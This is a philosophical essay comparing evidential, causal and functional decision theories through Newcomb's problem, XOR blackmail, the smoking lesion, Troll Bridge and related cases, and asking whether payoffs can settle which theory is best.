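Self-knowledge has the same effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain for an inclination towards one box or two, and the agent can detect the same inclination herself. She finds that she is inclined to take one box. If the predictor went by the inclination alone, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full whether she follows the inclination or changes her mind at the last moment:

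V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

So she takes both. If she had found herself inclined to take both, the figures would be $10,000 and $11,000, and she would still take both. Demski claims for this reason that EDT agents learn to two-box against such a predictor. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he also says that EDT and CDT do the same thing in the smoking lesion.

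Eells accepted two-boxing as the right result, but many people like EDT because it recommends one box. They can keep that recommendation if the predictor knows the agent's act better than she does, since nothing she can observe about herself then screens off her act from the prediction. An evidentialist may therefore smoke and also take one box, provided the predictor is good enough. The act doesn't cause what it is evidence for in either case, but the cases differ for her in how much evidence the act adds to what she already knows.

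### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a counterexample that still holds when the agent has self-knowledge, which they take from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if asked by letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. She has just read the letter, which explains all this.

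If she pays, the house must be sound. If she refuses, it must have termites. So

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

and an evidentialist pays. A causalist reasons that the termites are either there or not, and that paying won't remove them. On any fixed credence in termites, refusing has a U that is $1,000 higher.

In the smoking lesion, a common cause produced the correlation, and the agent could remove it by learning more about herself. Here the letter produces the correlation. Before the letter came, whether she was the sort of person who pays had nothing to do with whether she had termites. The letter arrives only for certain combinations of the two, so once she has it, each is evidence about the other. Even if she knows her desires completely and is nearly sure that she will pay, refusing would still mean that she has termites.

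Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 1% of the houses in each group have termites. The predictor sends letters to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and to the 100 refusers whose houses are infested. The payers hand over $9.9 million in total, and the refusers hand over nothing. Among people who receive a letter, paying is correlated with having no termites, but the payers as a group have just as many infested houses as the refusers and less money.

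An evidentialist who compares policies sees it this way too. If the probability of termites before any letter arrives is 1%, the average costs are

paying policy: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

refusing policy: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

She should refuse, and the weights are still probabilities conditional on the option. As in counterfactual mugging, she has to change both the options and the standpoint, because she would still pay if she changed only one.

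Garrabrant's remarks suggest that this repair rescues EDT. He gives XOR blackmail as an easy case in which EDT and CDT differ for an agent who uses everything she knows, and says that the updateless versions are much harder to separate. EDT does survive if it is only the claim that conditional probabilities should weight the outcomes. But most philosophers use "EDT" for Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent chooses between acts on her present credences. Defending that theory by changing the agent's options concedes that V ranked her original options badly. A causalist can refuse to pay without changing the options.

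The repair also isn't available to anyone who agrees with Hedden that only present decisions are options. By the homeowner's present credences, the damage is certain if she refuses. She could still pay, and defend doing so by pointing out that everyone who pays on reading the letter has a sound house. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor who knows how she reasons can then reliably extract money from her by sending carefully constructed good news.

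### Managing the news

Lewis charged EDT with managing the news and added that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him about EDT but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. One-boxing can't be ostrich-like in itself, because FDT also recommends it, and whatever is wrong with FDT's reasons, they have nothing to do with getting good news.

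Their own example concerns a prisoner, John. His captors have tossed a fair coin in private. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Meanwhile, he goes through two rounds, and in each one a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, the light flashes green with 90% probability and red with 10%. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it will flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen red. Should he pay?

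Obviously not, since the coin has already landed. But his probability of torture is 90% on the supposition that he doesn't pay, and lower on the supposition that he does. We can see why by imagining 200 prisoners who follow each policy, half of them with coins that landed tails:

| | Red flashes after tails | Red flashes after heads | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who don't pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |
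| Prisoners who pay | 189 | 29 | about 86.7% |

The rigged devices add nine red flashes on each side, so among prisoners who pay, red flashes are more common and each is weaker evidence of tails. The captors still torture 100 prisoners in each group. If John cares enough about torture, a drop of three percentage points is worth far more than a dollar to him, so paying has the higher V.

The calculation depends on how someone should reason when she doesn't know which round she is in, which philosophers disagree about. On one minority view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, so V gives him no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by having a second coin decide which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that no two flashes look alike. All the major views then give 90% and about 86.7%.

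An evidentialist may have a better reason for avoiding information. Suppose an evidentialist facing Newcomb's problem must either pay $1 or learn what is in the opaque box before she chooses. She knows she would take both boxes once she had seen inside, and that the predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take one box and probably find the million. So she pays the dollar to prevent her later self from making a choice she now thinks is bad. John has no such reason, because none of his later decisions depends on the light.

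Ahmed, replying to the general charge, prefers to reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes one think everything is fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because an evidentialist evaluates it using her current credences, and by those credences taking the pill is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but don't want to argue over the word, and they think paying is foolish whatever we call it.

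Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence doesn't help John, because the evidence comes from what he actually chooses, and no earlier urge or inclination could replace it. Jeffrey's ratifiability condition requires an agent to choose an option that still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this condition would plausibly change the verdict, but they are sceptical of it, partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

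The case resembles XOR blackmail. If John compares policies by the probabilities he had before the first light flashed, his chance of torture is 50% under either policy, and the paying policy costs him $1.09 on average, so he shouldn't pay. Isaacs and Levinstein say that their target is classic EDT. The example is very effective against that theory, but less effective against the use of conditional probabilities as such.

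### Options with probability zero

The tickle defence works best when an agent knows herself well, but V(A) is undefined if she is certain that she won't do A. This is because calculating P(S|A) means dividing by P(A), which is then zero. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who is offered a choice between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't put a value on taking the $100, so she takes the $1.

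The usual reply is that nobody should be completely certain about what she will do, because a stray cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her do the opposite. That makes V defined, but it may not make it sensible. Suppose anyone whom a ray affects in this way must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An agent who is almost sure that she will take the $1 must think that, if she takes the $100, a ray is to blame:

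V(take $100) = $100 − $1,000 = −$900

So she takes the $1, as she expected. If she had been almost sure of taking the $100 instead, then taking the $1 would have been evidence of a ray and would have had a value of about −$999, so she would have taken the $100, again as she expected. A causalist takes the $100 in either case, because her choice has no effect on the ray.

An evidentialist can blame the agent's beliefs. The agent had no good reason to be almost sure of taking the $1 before she had thought about it, and if she had left the matter open, V would have been higher for the $100. But her belief is true, since she does take the $1 and only a ray would have made her do otherwise. EDT gives her no way to see that she could take the $100 instead.

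Something similar happens in XOR blackmail if the homeowner sticks to single acts. The only way to stop her paying is to make her certain that she won't, which leaves V(pay) undefined. Against such defences, Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's complaint that EDT can't claim to be the correct theory of rational choice if an agent does well only when somebody else has worked out the best act and convinced her that she will do it.

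Some researchers who study agents as computer programs use an odd rule called the chicken rule. If the program ever assigns probability zero to one of its acts, it immediately performs that act. A program with consistent beliefs therefore never assigns probability zero to any of its acts, so the conditional probabilities in V never have a zero denominator and V is always defined.

### Troll Bridge

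Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes how the chicken rule can go wrong. A program must choose whether to cross a bridge. Getting across is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the program crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the version aimed at EDT, the dumb reason is the chicken rule, which makes the program cross if its probability of crossing is zero and stay put if its probability of staying put is zero. Otherwise the program takes the option with the higher V, and stays put if they are equal. It assigns probability 1 to anything it can prove.

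It seems that such a program should cross. If its reasoning is consistent, it will never assign probability zero to crossing and then cross, so the troll will never act. But the program can reason about itself as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose that I cross anyway. By the first supposition, V is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying put, so I can't have crossed because V was higher.
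3. I must therefore have crossed because my probability of crossing was zero, in which case the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to the last line. If a system of the relevant kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The program can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it becomes certain of this and does not cross.

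The program's caution would be reasonable if it merely judged an explosion likely, but it isn't weighing a risk. Demski points out that it would still refuse to cross if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, no matter how high a probability it assigned to its own logic being sound. A program that learns from experience can even cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof.

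Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent reasoning takes the place of the lesion. An inconsistent program would cross, and its inconsistency would also cause the explosion, so the program treats crossing as a sign that it is inconsistent. Eells's reply is hard to apply here, because a program of this kind can't prove that its own logic is consistent, whereas the smoker could learn from her urge what she would otherwise have learned from her act.

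One commenter thought the program's reasoning was sane, since a program that would cross only because of a faulty proof should not cross. Demski replies with a chess analogy. A player considering an unusual move should work out where it leads before asking whether she would have to be mad to play it. If she assumes madness first, her reasoning may be circular, because she rejects the move only for looking mad, and it looks mad only because she always rejects it.

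An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has a problem of the same kind without a troll, for readers to whom the troll seems like cheating. One act yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other yields 5.

Demski's worry is more telling because he thinks EDT gives the right account of what would happen if an agent acted. He defends this view in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* by arguing that if an agent's expectations about what would happen if she took an action differ from her expectations conditional on taking it, she will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose her money. He nevertheless considers Troll Bridge a real problem, in which agents who follow EDT do something silly.

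### Leaving well alone

Vassend's main argument against EDT uses an everyday example instead of predictors, lesions or trolls. Someone has a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. She doesn't know how to repair computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She reasons that leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work and that meddling will make it less likely to work, so she should leave it alone. According to Vassend, an evidentialist can't reason like this, because the two claims contradict each other under EDT.

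For example, a thermostat turns a heater on in cold weather and off in warm weather, with 90% accuracy. Cold and warm weather are equally likely. The owner can force the heater on, force it off, or leave it alone. The house is comfortable when the heater matches the weather, so the probability of comfort is 0.9 if she leaves it alone and 0.5 if she forces it on or off.

Vassend avoids giving probabilities to the acts, but the conflict is easiest to see with them. Let her be 80% confident that she will leave the heater alone. Then her overall probability of comfort is

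0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Learning that she will leave it alone raises this to 0.9. So leaving it alone does make a difference in the evidential sense. An overall probability is an average of the probabilities conditional on each act, and if some of those are below the average, another must be above it. A causalist avoids this difficulty by taking 0.9 as the probability for the undisturbed system and treating each act as an intervention that changes the system or leaves it as it was. Controlling for confounders doesn't help the evidentialist here, though it worked well enough in the smoking lesion case.

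An evidentialist who knows these figures still gives the right advice, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend grants that the verdicts aren't the issue. His argument concerns people who have no precise probabilities and can justify leaving the computer alone only by inference from the two claims. He anticipates the objection that EDT was never meant to capture inferences. He replies that if evidentialists may justify their conditional probabilities in any way they like, nothing distinguishes their theory from CDT. He adds that a complete theory of rational action should also explain why one act is more rational than another.

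The first reply seems too strong, because the two theories still disagree about Newcomb's problem when everyone accepts the same conditional probabilities. The evidentialist can also make an inference very close to Vassend's: the computer is more likely to work given that the agent leaves it alone than given that she meddles, so she should leave it alone. This inference only compares the options, which is all a choice requires, and it needs no exact probabilities. She can even believe that leaving the computer alone has no causal effect on it, but she can't express that belief by setting a conditional probability equal to an unconditional one. This limits what she can express with conditional probabilities, but it gives her no reason to choose differently.

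### Where the fault lies

When V ranks a bad option highest, the fault may lie in the definition of E, in the options and the standpoint from which the agent compares them, or in her beliefs. One way to find the fault is to change one of these while holding the others fixed, and see whether a bad option still ranks highest.

By this test, the smoking lesion is mostly an objection to the agent's beliefs. When she takes account of her urge, smoking has the higher V, unless the lesion also works in ways she can't detect. The cosmic ray case is the same kind of objection, since an agent who begins with an open mind takes the $100. In XOR blackmail and the torture case, the agent chooses badly even though her beliefs are accurate. She avoids this if she compares policies using her earlier probabilities, so these cases are objections to the options she compares and the standpoint from which she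 compares them.

A causalist will say that the test favours the evidential definition. Replacing V with U also removes the bad advice in all four cases. It takes one change instead of several and leaves the agent's beliefs and options alone. That is true, so the cases count against the combination of conditional probabilities, single acts and present credences used by an agent who may not know herself well. They don't determine which part of that combination to give up.

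A case counts against the definition of E in particular only if no other repair resolves it. The charge of managing the news is aimed at E, but in Newcomb's problem it depends on the assumption that one-boxing is a mistake, and in the torture case a change of policy answers it. Vassend's argument also targets E, but it doesn't change the recommendations. Troll Bridge is the most serious candidate, because the program's beliefs agree with every proof it can find and it goes wrong by treating its own act as an observation. Even there, the chicken rule may be at fault instead. Demski doesn't think researchers can just drop the rule, because without it programs reject good options because of spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. He suggests that avoiding both problems may require a full account of what would follow if a program did something it provably doesn't do, or that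 Troll Bridge may just be too hard.

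## Can winning decide between decision theories?

Every counterexample to EDT relies on a judgement that the option with the highest V is a bad one. A test that didn't depend on such judgements would be more convincing, and the obvious one is to compare how much money people end up with. In Newcomb's problem, nearly all the millionaires took one box, so one-boxers can argue that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would be rich too.

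### Money set aside in advance

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes two arguments behind this taunt. The weaker one is that a rational agent maximises expected return, which, if the predictor is 90% reliable, is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But "expected return" here is another name for V, and causalists deny that a rational agent maximises V. The better argument starts from the fact, accepted by both sides, that followers of EDT leave Newcomb's problem richer, on average, than followers of CDT. The best explanation, on this argument, is that EDT gives better advice.

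Causalists have another explanation, which Gibbard and Harper gave first and Lewis later endorsed. The predictor reserves the million for people it expects to choose irrationally. A two-boxer usually leaves with $1,000 because that was all she could take. A one-boxer who leaves with the million could have had $1,000 more.

Wells supports this with a variant in which an observer looks at the agent's eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if they seem to be blue. Every month a blue-eyed man takes one box and collects $1,000,000, while a green-eyed man takes both and collects $1,000. The blue-eyed man is richer because of his eye colour, even though he throws away $1,000 a month by taking only one box. Even an evidentialist would take both boxes here, because she already knows her eye colour and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Wells then supposes that the predictor in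 Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan that tests for some neural property common among one-boxers. In his view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes do in the variant.

An evidentialist will point out that a green-eyed man who switched to taking one box would stay poor, whereas hardly anybody who takes one box in Newcomb's problem is poor. Causalists agree about the correlation but don't think it gives anyone a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

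Their explanation can sound too convenient. In the satirical dialogue *Newcomb University*, an expert in avoiding electric shocks puts his fingers into certain outlets and gets shocked, as do his fellow experts. He considers children, animals and first-year students irrational because they keep their fingers out, though they avoid the shocks. The dialogue suggests that people who are really skilled at avoiding shocks should get fewer of them.

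Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to the claim that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and the two sides disagree about whether taking one box is irrational. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as saying only that the predictor rewards a choice that is in fact irrational. He thinks causalists who believe this should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

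Lewis wanted a case that would let him ask evidentialists the same question, but he concluded that none could exist. If an evidentialist were certain that a predictor had attached a fortune to one of her options, that option would have the higher V and she would take it.

### What counts as doing better

Both sides agree about who gets how much, so they must disagree about which amounts to compare. We could compare what this agent gets with what she would have got by choosing differently, with the same contents in the boxes. We could take people who had the same information as her and compare those who chose as she did with those who chose differently. Or we could compare people by the policies they had before the predictor made its prediction.

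The table shows which choice does better by each comparison. The right-hand column covers a version with transparent boxes, where the agent can see the million and the predictor has predicted what she would do on seeing it. The predictor is 99% accurate.

| Comparison | Ordinary version | Transparent version, million in view |
|---|---|---|
| What this agent would gain with the boxes as they are | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
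| Average among agents with the same information who chose as she did | One box, by $979,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Average for a policy fixed before the prediction | One box, by $979,000 | One box, by about $979,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes in each version, so it wins if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed. EDT recommends one box in the ordinary version and both in the transparent version, so it wins if we average over agents who had the same information. FDT and the updateless theories recommend one box in each, so they win if we compare policies. Greene points out that evidentialists and causalists both tend to end up poor in a world of transparent boxes, so followers of another theory could ask both groups why they aren't rich.

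People who take one box often seem to have policies in mind. Schwarz reports that few of the students who favoured one-boxing in his recent undergraduate class were evidentialists.

There is no agreed performance metric, a rule for saying which of two decision theories does better in a given problem. Caspar Oesterheld suspects that choosing a metric is no easier than choosing a theory, because it is fairly easy to work out which theory a plausible metric favours and equally easy to construct a metric that favours a given theory. If he is right, someone who argues for a theory from its performance has already chosen the theory by choosing the metric.

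In XOR blackmail, an experiment that measured success by the utilities stated in the problem would give two answers, depending on which homeowners we average over. Among all homeowners, those who would refuse to pay lose less on average, but among those who receive a letter, the payers lose less. The results would not settle which average to use. Averaging over all homeowners scores policies, while averaging over the recipients scores acts, given what the recipients know.

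We can use payoffs to judge between theories when the different comparisons agree. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. Every month, Watson takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley pays $3,000 for it and loses $2,000 on average. Watson does better by $3,000 whether we hold the contents fixed, compare people with the same information or compare policies. A theory on which people should choose as Dudley does would be a bad one, and its followers' losses would be good evidence of that. Oesterheld's thesis applies to theories that pass tests of this kind.

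### Better in which sense?

The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives a longer list, with eight meanings of "a better theory" that differ in what we imagine changing. Suppose a miracle interrupts the laws of nature at the moment of choice and makes the agent act as the theory prescribes. The predictor didn't foresee the miracle, so its prediction need not match her choice, and CDT does better. EDT does better if there is no miracle and we compare actual agents who usually choose what the theory favours with those who don't. The post describes this as more or less the definition of EDT.

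We could also compare agents who consciously apply different theories, which would give a different result if a demon punished people for applying one of them. The miracle could happen earlier, when the agent's character or programming is fixed, and could give her either a tendency to choose what the theory favours or a habit of applying it. We could ask whether people who are inclined to accept the theory when they consider it do better than people who aren't. The last two meanings concern whether programmers produce more successful agents if they write agents that reason in a certain way, and whether they do so if they themselves believe a certain theory.

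The author concludes that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best. On this view, arguments about decision theories are like arguments about programming languages, and once we say exactly what we want from a theory, nothing is left to debate.

That goes further than Oesterheld's thesis and needs more support. "Better" may have eight meanings, but one of them could still be the one that matters for rational choice. Gibbard and Harper argued that rational choice depends on how well an act promotes the agent's ends. The list shows that counting money can't establish their view, but it doesn't rule out other arguments for it.

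One commenter on the post compares decision theory to chemistry before the discovery of the elements. There might have seemed to be many ways to classify materials, with none the best, until people found one that was far more accurate and useful than the others. Another commenter replies that this comparison suits people who want to build useful agents, but most people who argue about decision theory seem to be asking what it is rational to do.

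The post also includes a joke theory called Floating Decision Theory, which agrees with CDT except that it tells someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. People who floated would do much better than people who fell, but this doesn't support the theory, because they can't choose to float. The author thinks Newcomb's problem has a similar fault, because we have to treat the agent's choice as free while assuming that a predictor already knows it. That seems too strong, since the agent's beliefs and desires still affect which boxes she takes. But the joke does show that we can't count an option's payoff in a theory's favour until we have established that the option is available.

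### Payoffs can't justify a list of options

Kollin makes this point about FDT by inventing "genetic decision theory", which identifies an agent with her genetic material, so an agent and her identical twin count as one agent. If they play the prisoner's dilemma, the only possibilities under this theory are that both cooperate or both defect. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and mutual defection is worth $1,000, so she cooperates. By this reckoning, the theory outperforms CDT, whose followers defect and get $1,000 each.

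This doesn't show that agents are their genes, because the theory does well by assuming that the twins will choose alike, an assumption Kollin never argued for. He thinks the same is true when people praise FDT for recommending cooperation with a psychological twin. FDT gets the better result by treating two people's decisions as the output of one algorithm, so the better result can't be a reason for treating them that way. He compares this to two hedonistic utilitarians who disagree only about which beings are conscious. They will often recommend different acts, but their recommendations aren't evidence of which of them is right about consciousness.

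An obvious objection is that people who follow genetic decision theory would lose money. Identical twins often choose differently. If one cooperates because of their shared genes and the other follows CDT, the cooperator gets nothing when she could have had $1,000. So payoffs seem to count against the theory after all.

Kollin agrees that it is a bad theory of what an agent is, but replies that its fault is making false predictions about twins, which we can discover by watching twins, without adding up anybody's winnings. His reply seems right, and it also explains why the same method won't settle the dispute about FDT. Causalists already agree that an exact psychological duplicate will choose as the agent does. They disagree with defenders of FDT about whether the duplicate's choice is part of what the agent is choosing, and further observation of duplicates wouldn't settle that.

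A similar problem affects comparisons between FDT and EDT. In the smoking lesion, FDT recommends smoking and EDT, as usually stated, recommends abstaining. Kollin points out that FDT differs from EDT both in using causal reasoning and in regarding the agent as an algorithm. An evidentialist who regarded herself as an algorithm could reason that she would be smoking because her decision theory recommended it. That would set her apart from the people the statistics describe, so her smoking would not be a sign of the lesion, and she would smoke too. The case therefore doesn't show that FDT's superiority comes from its causal reasoning.

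### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that FDT wins in every problem. Somebody can always invent a problem that leaves followers of a given theory worse off. In an example from the forum discussion *How can we compare decision theories?*, a predictor called Omega offers an agent two envelopes. The right-hand envelope contains $1,000, and the left-hand one contains $1 billion only if the agent isn't using decision theory A to choose between them. Followers of A can't get the billion whichever envelope they take, but that is hardly a defect in A.

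To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the comparison to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and often better. Their restriction also excludes a subtler case from the same discussion. Omega finds some other problem where A and B recommend different acts, simulates what the agent would do there, and rewards her for choosing as B recommends, all without looking at her theory. Her winnings then depend on her behaviour in a different dilemma, so the problem isn't fair.

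Schwarz, who had refereed their work for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the restriction isn't neutral. His main question about fairness is what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will say this is the right standard. Causalists will say the ordinary Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends both on what the agent does now and on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

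Everyone can agree to ignore cases where demons punish people for the decision theory they hold. This answers the complaint that any theory can be made to lose, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. To count that problem as fair, we must already think that a prediction of the agent's choice should be grouped with her behaviour rather than her circumstances.

### Testing theories like medicines

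Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing a medicine, who varies one thing, the independent variable, and controls for everything else that might confuse the result. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, but must first decide what to vary. If we vary the agent's act, we start after the prediction has been made, and taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's theory, we start when she could first adopt one, before the prediction. Agents whose theory recommends taking one box then tend to get $1,000,000, and the others tend to get $1,000.

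Both experiments are about what causes what. Greene therefore thinks someone can favour taking one box while using a causal definition of expected utility, and that the usual contrast between V and U distracts from the real disagreement. He calls a theory "success-first" if the reason for accepting it is that people who use it do well. He traces the idea to the philosophers David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham.

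He sets conditions for a proper test of a decision theory. The agent must have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, so that we don't blame the theory for her ignorance. The problem must also not reward or punish her for the theory itself. Similarly, a trial in which somebody poisoned everyone who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment was worse than a placebo. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor responds to the choice it expects, not to the theory behind it.

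In the smoking lesion, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so the theory that does best recommends smoking. Success-first theories are therefore meant to recommend both taking one box and smoking, a combination that many people find attractive. EDT gives the same answers only if self-knowledge screens off the act from the lesion but not from the prediction.

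Greene's main reason for varying the theory is that rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, we would expect the more rational one to do better. A causalist can accept this but deny that the one-boxer and the two-boxer had equal luck, because only the one-boxer found a full box. Greene would answer that the one-boxer's theory caused the box to be full. But whether the box's contents count as luck or as an effect of the theory is the same question as what to vary, so his principle doesn't answer it.

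His experiment also has a limit that would surprise most one-boxers. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopted could have influenced it. Greene says such a problem tests whatever produced the agent, not her own rationality.

Greene doesn't think any existing theory is fully satisfactory. McClennen's resolute agent takes one box only if she resolved to do so before the prediction, and in the usual story she first hears of the predictor when she is standing in front of the boxes. Under Meacham's theory she needs no such resolution, because she should follow the strategy she would have chosen using her initial credences, before she had any evidence. But if she evaluates strategies causally, her choice depends on the initial probability she gave to the prediction still being in the future. With a nearly perfect predictor, she takes both boxes if that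 probability was below about 0.001. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty because its recommendations don't depend on when anything happened.

### Going by experience

A person could repeat what has worked instead of relying on thought experiments. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, proves that an agent who learns this way ends up following EDT, though the proof is trivial, as he says. Over many rounds of Newcomb's problem, the average winnings after each choice approach that choice's V, so someone who chooses by those averages takes one box.

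That is a helpful way to understand EDT, but a causalist won't accept it as evidence for the theory. She will say that the record combines what each choice caused with what was already in the boxes. If the predictor had responded to eye colour, and people with different eye colours had pooled their results, the record would still have favoured taking one box.

Clifton and DiGiovanni, in *Winning isn't enough*, argue more generally that success gives very little guidance about how to think or choose. They consider four things that "winning" might mean. One is never following a plan that is certain to leave the agent worse off than another plan would. Arguments like the money pump show that an agent who avoids such plans behaves as if she had some set of probabilities and utilities, but they don't determine which probabilities she should have.

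Winning could mean using a method whose results approach the best possible ones over time. That is reassuring for someone who can retry as often as she likes and see how each attempt turned out. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, are mostly concerned with decisions where a single mistake may have irreversible consequences and nobody can observe the outcomes that matter most.

Winning could mean having done well so far. But a good record is a reason for confidence only if whatever produced it is still at work. Going with one's gut may be a good way to judge people and a bad way to pick stocks, and we know this because we have beliefs about how intuition works. If past success were the only support for those beliefs, we would face a regress. Finally, winning could mean recommending the choices that seemed right to us beforehand. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this a strange test for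 anyone who thinks we should assess acts by their consequences.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that beliefs and decisions have to rest partly on principles that we accept independently of their results, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. A commenter on their post objects that we would abandon any such principle if it kept misleading us, so we do accept it for its results. The post contains a reply, credited to Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that Occam's razor worked until a certain day in 2007 and then stopped fits all the evidence up to that day as well as the hypothesis that it still works. We reject the first hypothesis because it is more complicated, which is itself a use of Occam's razor. The commenter may be right that a bad enough record would make us give up a principle, but a good record can't justify one by itself.

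### Looking for a case that both sides must accept

Perhaps a theory can do badly in some problem by its own followers' standards. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed such a problem for EDT in 2008. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, an agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

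If the predictor tells an evidentialist she will win her bet, she expects to gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If the predictor tells her she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox. But the Red Sox lose nine games in ten, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causalist who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a game.

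Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied that this argument switches between two points of view. Before the agent hears from the predictor, she expects to do worse by betting on the Red Sox, but EDT doesn't yet recommend that bet. Once she has heard, EDT does recommend it, and she is right to expect to do better by making it. People who learn that they will win always get more if they bet on the Red Sox, and people who learn that they will lose always lose less if they do.

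Wells accepts this reply and adds that causalists don't reliably bet on the Yankees. If a causalist hears that she will lose her bet and expects to bet on the Yankees, she must expect the Yankees to lose, which makes the Red Sox look better. If she then expects to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees look better.

Wells's own case is meant to avoid both problems. It uses the same box. A fair coin determines whether the box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. This time a predictor who knows what is in the box predicts whether she will buy it, and sets a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take the box for free, and off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to buy it. In the other two cases the predictor sets the light by tossing a coin. The agent can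 look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

If the predictor is always right, the average results for people who look are:

| | Light on | Light off | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

People who buy the box do better than people who take it for free, both among those who see the light on and among those who see it off, but they do worse overall. This is possible because three quarters of those who take it for free see the light on, compared with one quarter of buyers.

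An evidentialist who looks will therefore buy the box whatever she sees, and she knows this in advance. So she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks and takes the box for free, since buying it costs $3,000 and doesn't change what is inside. She gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined the contents before the predictor did anything, so the predictor can't have given causalists better boxes. Wells concludes that the difference must come from how the two agents choose, and he rejects evidential decision theory.

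An evidentialist might answer that she is poor only because she can't commit to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't either, so this can't explain why one does better than the other.

She could also borrow Ahmed and Price's reply and say that at no stage would she do worse, on average, than people in her position who chose differently. Paying the fee gives her a better average than looking, given what she would do if she looked. Once she has paid, she takes the box for free, which is better than buying it. If she had looked, buying the box would have given her a better average than people with the same information got by taking it for free. Wells can say that she loses only by comparing her whole plan with the causalist's.

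But the comparison is fair in one important respect, because both agents get equally good boxes, which isn't true in Newcomb's problem. The case is therefore more damaging to EDT than Arntzenius's, but it doesn't particularly damage the use of conditional probabilities. An evidentialist who compares policies by her credences before she sees the light will value looking and then taking the box for free at $1,000, more than any other policy, and if she is updateless she will carry it out. As in XOR blackmail, the loss comes from using V to evaluate single acts by present credences.

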